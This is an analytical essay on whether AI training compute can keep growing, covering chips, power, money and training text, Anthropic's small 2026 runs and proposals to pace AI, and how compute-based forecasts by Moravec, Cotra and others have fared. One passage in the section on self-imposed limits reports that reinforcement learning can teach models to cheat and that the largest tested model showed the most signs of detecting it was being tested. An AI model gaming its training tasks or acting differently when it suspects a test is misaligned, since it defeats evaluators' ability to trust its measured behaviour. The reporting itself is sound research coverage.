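Better methods and data may have caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, but the company's researchers and the AI models that help them also have far more chips than they had two years ago. The old argument assumes that the number of chips will keep growing.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can keep growing faster than the supply of chips only while the largest training runs use a rising share of that supply, which cannot continue indefinitely.

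### Where the fivefold growth comes from

More chips, better chips and longer runs all contribute to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI studied 38 leading models released since 2020 and found that training runs lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute by these two numbers leaves about 2.4-fold yearly growth in the value of the chips that a run uses, which is roughly the growth in their number.

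| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.4 | 54% |
| Better chips | 1.5 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |

Epoch AI's figure for training costs, which have risen 3.5-fold a year, fits this split. Spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute.

In a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading ones grew only 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Longer training runs bring the growth in training compute to 3.5-fold a year, which is still below the fivefold rate. Laboratories may have made up the difference by using more of each machine, linking several sites or switching to number formats that chips process faster. The fivefold rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6, and companies have disclosed little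 about their largest runs since early 2025.

### When one run would need every chip

Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 5-fold yearly growth, so the hardware used by the largest run has to grow by 5/1.4, or about 3.6-fold a year. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that run's share of it grows by 3.6/2.5, or about 1.43-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the hardware has to grow 5-fold a year, and the share doubles every year. The table starts from an illustrative share of 3%.

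| Years from now | Share if runs keep getting longer | Share if runs stop getting longer now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 48% |
| 5 | 18% | 96% |
| 8 | 52% | Impossible |
| 10 | Impossible | Impossible |

One run would need every AI chip in the world after about ten years if runs keep getting longer, or after about five if they don't. These estimates assume that the largest run starts at 3% of world capacity, but a smaller share would make little difference. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of peak speed the run would have occupied some 160,000 H100s for three months, probably between 1 and 2% of world capacity at the time. Starting from 1.5% adds only two years to the first estimate and one to the second. In practice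 the limit would come sooner, because other customers also want chips. A run that could get at most a quarter of the world's capacity would reach that limit after six years, or after three if runs stopped getting longer.

The growth rate of the chip supply matters more. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of all AI chips, old and new, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would be more than 40 years before a single training run needed every chip, or about eight years if runs stopped getting longer. But the total grew so fast partly because sales grew about sixfold in 2023. If sales now grow 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will slow towards that rate as recent chips come to make up most of the total.

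### Why runs may stop getting longer

Chips and methods improve while a run is under way, so a laboratory that starts early has to work with older ones. Suppose it must finish by a fixed date. Each month it waits costs a month of computing, but the remaining months then benefit from better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold per dollar. The combined rate of improvement, g, is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and a run lasting L years achieves effective compute proportional to

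L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L is 1/g, which is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The limit of about nine months is soft, since a year-long training run would achieve almost as much. Faster progress in methods would lower the limit. If methods improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training combined, the best length for a run would be under five months. AI that speeds up research therefore gives laboratories a reason to train for less time.

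If the trend since 2020 continues, leading training runs will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If the biggest runs still take only three or four months, as outsiders usually estimate, and lengthen 1.4-fold a year, they would not reach nine months until at least 2029. When runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless laboratories build data centres faster or spread each run over more of them.

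### Electric power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold by about the end of 2025 have the combined peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, of more than 15 million H100s. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networks and the building need power too. The total would therefore be more than 20 gigawatts, or about 4% of average electricity use in the United States.

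A single large training run needs much of its computing power in one place, or in a few places with fast links between them. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The biggest sites now draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no one builds a larger site before then, the capacity of the largest data centre will have grown about 2.2-fold a year, well short of the 3.6-fold needed to match the trend in training runs. To stay on that trend, the largest runs would have to use several sites at once.

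Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so projects already under way will largely determine how much computing power is available in 2028. The power needs of leading supercomputers doubled every year up to 2025. Four more doublings from one gigawatt would bring the largest supercomputer to 16 gigawatts at the end of 2030, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors. Companies' total power use across many sites has grown faster than this. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

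*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) compares four limits on the size of training runs: power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It identifies power as the tightest limit and concludes that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, which is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would pass this size in the spring of 2029.

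### Chips and memory

The capacity of new AI chips now doubles every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that this growth is still slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun to ship its Rubin chips, but Epoch AI notes that none appeared in the company's reported sales up to July.

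The supply of computing power can still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the gain came from a shift to more powerful chips. One company's good quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it shows that a chipmaker can raise its output quickly when the parts are available.

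The part in shortest supply is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats it as the bottleneck for the whole industry and uses projected memory shipments to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers can produce through 2027. Delays in building data centres could leave some of those chips idle.

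Prices also point to a shortage. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but they also make each training run more expensive.

### Money

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has risen about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Spending 1.7 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar buys 2.5 times as much capacity, which matches the yearly growth in new capacity. If spending stayed flat, the capacity added each year would be only 1.49 times that added the year before, although total capacity would keep rising for years.

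Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and used up most of the cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI therefore doubts that computing power can keep growing fourfold a year, the recent pace at OpenAI, once the leading laboratories' growth depends on total chip production. Chips improve 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year to sustain that pace. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, compared with world output today of somewhat over $100 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI first makes the whole economy grow much faster.

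Anthropic has bet heavily on growth. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That sum would cover 22 years of computing at the third quarter's rate, but only two and a half years if spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

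Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144%. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year, enough to keep up with the growth in compute spending. But the company would be in difficulty if growth slowed much further, because it would still have to meet the commitments. It already reported an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

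### Training text

Researchers once expected a shortage of text to be the first limit. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues projected that language models would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision was less pessimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to work as well as books and similar sources. It estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with an interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that models would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

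A short calculation gives a similar date. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a network trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so its training compute is

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 300 trillion tokens, this comes to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 54 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount around the start of 2028. Companies that train small networks on much more text than this ratio implies would run out of text sooner.

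Laboratories can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on a text four times works almost as well as having four times as much new text, and that each further pass helps less. Four passes would make 300 trillion tokens about as useful as 1,200 trillion. Since compute grows as the square of the number of tokens, this would allow 16 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that postpones the limit by less than two years.

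Extra computing power can also partly replace training text. For *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained small networks on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. They discouraged large parameter values much more strongly than usual and combined the predictions of several networks. They estimate that this approach reaches the same loss as the standard one with about a fifth of the text. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the saving would be as large with trillions of tokens.

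Synthetic text seems to work best as a supplement. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At the larger data budgets, models trained on about one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and model-written textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss on many subjects. Mixing therefore stretches the supply of human writing but still requires a good deal of it. The study measured how well models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether models trained this way learn a wider range of skills.

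Forecasts to 2030 vary widely. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up research. Epoch AI expects on its trends page that growth in compute, power and cost will continue through 2030, but writes in its article on the laboratories' share of chips that growth in compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Both can be right, because the leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the industry for several years by taking a larger share of its chips.

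### Total capacity and the largest run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. The total is probably still below half with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included. Much of the rest is used to run smaller companies' models, recommend posts and ads, or generate images and audio.

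Laboratories can increase their compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the world's capacity. In Epoch AI's example, two laboratories start with a combined 20% of that capacity and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Training compute could therefore keep rising quickly for a while even if chip production slowed.

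The opposite seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used much less. These included models that were the most capable in the world when released. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year from then, they would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, at least 70 times as much as these Claude models used.

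A shortage of chips can't explain such small runs. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, which at 40% of peak speed could do 10^26 operations in about three days. According to the same report, Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. But he thinks a developer under no restrictions might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run.

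McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, as a reader points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, but it may leave out the compute used to create synthetic data or to train larger models whose output a Claude model learned from. Even so, the statement is strong evidence that the fivefold trend no longer describes every leading laboratory, and that models can improve quickly without it.

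The capacity to run models may now matter as much as the size of the largest training run for the range of things networks can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much work the world's chips could do running agents, which complete long tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The two can grow at different rates because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, so faster memory raises output even when arithmetic speed stays the same.

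Li and Bye calculate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Longer reasoning has already given networks abilities that a single pass could not provide, so this capacity could widen what they do even if pretraining runs stopped growing. However, chips that are serving customers can't be used for training or experiments at the same time.

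### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its parameters from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

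The delay sets AI progress back by only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run will start with better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress reduces the compute needed for the same result by about 12%.

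*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules for AI companies, including one to limit how fast AI can improve AI. It would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table compares the published estimates of the delay from each measure.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
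|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
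| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15% on compute for making models more capable, from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the waits achieve so little because researchers would carry on with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate on the group's site, so the figures in the table don't independently confirm one another. All the figures also depend on the assumption that AI will soon take over AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day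 wait hopelessly short.

Pachocki has proposed a limit on loss instead. Each laboratory would commit not to train a model below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The delay would depend on where laboratories set the limits and how quickly they met the conditions. Kaplan fears that laboratories would respond by building smaller base models and training them with far more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was in a test.

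Rules based on the size of a single training run may miss many important models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for their rules on the most advanced models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million to $210 million, which many companies and governments could afford. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would fail for the same reason.

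*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting a company's research as a whole. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would move computing power from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. In the proposal's example, a company cuts the share of compute it spends on making models more capable from 64% to 15%, a 4.3-fold reduction. The compute of the leading laboratories has been growing about fourfold a year, so a delay of about a year is plausible. The plan depends on sorting research correctly, which is difficult when the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, and includes a first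 snapshot of Anthropic's own.

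## Forecasts made from computing power, and how they have fared

Forecasting what neural networks will do from growth in computing power requires a growth rate and a way to convert computing power into abilities. The conversion is harder. Some forecasters compare computers with the brain, some extend past trends in test results, and some simulate how AI would speed up AI research.

### Moravec's comparison with the brain

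Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that machines gain abilities at about the pace that researchers get faster computers. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. To estimate the speed a whole mind would need, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job.

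1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement, and updates them about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.
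4. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each stores one byte, the computer also needs 100 terabytes of memory.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when it played, about 1/30 of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked with about 1/30 efficiency on a task as strange as chess. The check is weak because he had no independent evidence for that fraction.

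Moravec then asked when a computer this fast would cost $1,000, since nobody would replace a person with a machine that costs more. By 1998 individual AI researchers had about 500 MIPS to work with, so speed had to grow 200,000-fold, or almost 18 doublings. Speed was then doubling every year, and at that rate computers would have reached the target in about 2016. With a doubling every 18 months, the date would be about 2024. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

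The same paper explains why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful for their price between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank, and their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. By contrast, Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

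Moravec also predicted that computers would match people at a wider range of abilities. He pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by growing computer performance, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

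### What Moravec got right and wrong

Chips reached Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second well before 2030. The V100, which many laboratories used around 2020, can do up to 1.25 × 10^14, and an H100, which does about ten times Moravec's figure, rents for $2 to $3 an hour. The comparison is loose, because these chips do simple arithmetic at low precision and he was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer. Prices fell more slowly than he expected. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and growth at that rate from 500 MIPS in 1998 would reach his target in 2028, still before 2030.

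Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second is also reasonable for running a trained network. A model of Chinchilla's size needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so that speed would be enough for about 700 tokens a second, ignoring memory. Memory is an obstacle, however. Moravec believed that the ratio of memory to speed stays constant, at about one byte for each instruction per second. An H100 is ten times as fast as his brain-equivalent computer but has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, less than a thousandth of his 100 terabytes.

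Moravec's larger omission was the computing needed for training. A computer with his 10^14 operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4. But he did foresee how companies now train and sell neural networks. He wrote that big computers "at the factory" would learn from large training sets, and that the results would be copied into many cheaper machines.

Yet he did not expect anyone to use the biggest computers for AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. As his own remark about copying implies, the cost of one training run can be spread over millions of users. Companies eventually realized this and spent far more than $20 million.

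The order in which abilities arrived fits Moravec's landscape fairly well. Computers became good at chess first and at theorem proving later, and robots still handle objects less reliably than people do. Conversation is an exception. Moravec placed social interaction among the highest peaks, but language models could converse well years before they could prove important theorems.

His success with the 1998 forecast looks less impressive beside his earlier ones, which Moravec lists in the 2004 account:

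| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

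Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold in 24 years. The last tenfold rise came from comparing the brain and the retina by volume instead of by number of nerve cells, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. His early forecasts of when machines would reach human equivalence were much too soon, mainly because nobody paid for the machines. He was even more hopeful at the time than the table suggests. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) describes a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

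Bostrom (1998) used similar reasoning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, arguing from estimates of the brain's processing power that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), put the brain at 10^16 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and still expected human-level AI by 2029. A hundredfold difference in the target changes the forecast date by only about 11 years if computing power grows 1.5-fold a year, and by less than seven if it doubles yearly.

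### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a long report that tried to fill the gap Moravec had left. She asked how much computing power it would take to *train* a network able to transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

Nobody knew how much computing would be needed, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which is about 10^24 operations over 30 years at 10^15 operations a second. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much, and it still lacked many human abilities, so this anchor alone is too low for networks of the present kind. The largest anchor is the computation done by all animals' brains over the course of evolution, which Cotra estimated at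 about 10^45 operations.

For the anchors in between, Cotra assumed a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The total computation also depends on how long each example lasts, so learning from one-hour attempts takes 3,600 times as much as learning from the same number of one-second attempts. Cotra then weighted and combined the anchors and compared the result with projected growth in effective compute. The median date was in the early 2050s.

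In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's projections with what had happened. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices well. But she expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates that they improved threefold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she projected. By these figures, faster improvement in methods accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra had left out.

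A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the distance to be covered was about twelve orders of magnitude:

| Growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10^12-fold | Date, starting from 2020 | Effect of a target 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 22 | 2042 | 3.6 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 12 | 2032 | 1.9 years |

The growth rate turned out to matter more than the strangeness of the anchors, which drew much of the criticism. Cotra based her estimate of progress in methods mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because an economically transformative task is harder to optimise for than one image test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her adjustment went the wrong way, perhaps because the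 best methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she had changed the milestone. She had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow. More computing power had little to do with the shift in her forecast.

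In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. Those limits may also have been too narrow. Astral Codex Ten notes that the original report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had warned of this. Cotra's model used a single value for inputs such as the rate of progress in methods, when a range would have shown how uncertain the result was.

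### A forecast worked through

The recent growth rates make it possible to work out a forecast in a few lines. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and compute efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Under the published formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^0.154, where C is compute. After one year, the share of reducible loss that remains is

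15^(−0.154) ≈ 0.66

The reducible loss, the part that more computing power can remove, therefore falls by about a third a year. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of new chips does, effective compute grows 7.5-fold and the reducible loss falls by about a quarter.

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, falls between these two cases. It multiplies a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in investment and a threefold gain from methods. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10 to be cautious.

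| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fall in reducible loss in one year | Reducible loss left after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 34% | 19% |
| 10-fold | 30% | 24% |
| 7.5-fold | 27% | 29% |

The forecast of loss does not depend much on the supply of chips. The corrected formula gives somewhat larger yearly falls, of 39%, 34% and 30%, but they are just as close together. Anyone who trusts the scaling law can be fairly confident about the loss a few years ahead.

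But users care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, and the forecast depends heavily on how one converts loss into abilities. If one mistake spoils a task and the rate of mistakes is proportional to the reducible loss, a yearly fall of a third in that loss makes the longest feasible task about 1.5 times as long each year. If networks instead learn skills in order of how often text requires them, as one theory of scaling holds, the same fall multiplies the number of skills learned by 3.4 each year, given the exponent used earlier.

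Measured progress has been much faster than the first conversion implies. METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so it grew nearly fourfold a year and well over a thousandfold in six years. The one-mistake model would have predicted a twelvefold increase. It leaves out error correction and the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The 3.4-fold figure is closer to the measured growth, but this may be a coincidence, since the number of skills and the length of a task are different quantities.

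*From AGI to ASI* treats converting effective compute into ability as the hard part of the problem. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times the effective compute, exponential growth in compute brings steady progress. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. The paper considers both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

The paper also forecasts that more people will be able to afford what the best networks can do now. This forecast needs no conversion, because it concerns abilities that networks already have. Better chips and methods should cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This is a safer forecast than one about new abilities, but assuming that costs will fall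 this fast for a decade is still a long extrapolation.

### Extending a trend in abilities

A forecaster can measure ability directly and extend the trend, instead of converting computing power into ability. The forecast still depends on growth in computing power, which is one of the causes that must continue for the trend to hold.

In January 2026 Cotra used this method on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The best model then had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on programming tasks, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, and she gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would be less than 15 hours.

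Cotra revised the forecast after about two months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that she no longer thought it likely that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that their time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

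The measure was also becoming less precise. The interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once.

The time horizon may also be meaningful only up to a point. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide up a year-long project. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. Dividing up six months of work might itself take two months.

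A single trend in programming can't show whether the range of abilities is widening, so the more useful part of Cotra's exercise is a list of ten tasks in five fields. In each field she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored the list in mid-August:

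| Field | Task given an 80% chance | Task given a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival: not done |
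| Game design | Make a simple game with two hours of play: probably done | Make an excellent game with ten hours of play: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and organising events and video roughly on schedule. The journal paper milestone was met only in spirit. AI had proved results of that standard, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough in writing. She thought organising a wedding would expose the agents' lack of reliability and judgement. She admitted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

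### Models in which research speeds itself up

A forecast that extends a trend will be too late if AI speeds up that trend. In 2023, Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model, which moved its median forecast from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's version gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates. Correcting the growth rates changed the date more than adding the feedback did.

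The AI Futures Project combines feedback with the time horizon, using METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would take to build. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months after the group published its model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

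Such models are useful for showing which assumptions matter, but uncertainty in any input makes their predicted dates uncertain too. The most important input is whether the speed-up of research can sustain itself, which the measurements from 2026 don't settle.

In a late-November podcast debate, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil attributes most of the difference to whether AI research, with a fixed stock of chips and data, would speed itself up through many orders of magnitude or fizzle out early. He thinks there is too little evidence for a long run of such gains. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

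### What forecasters expected in 2026

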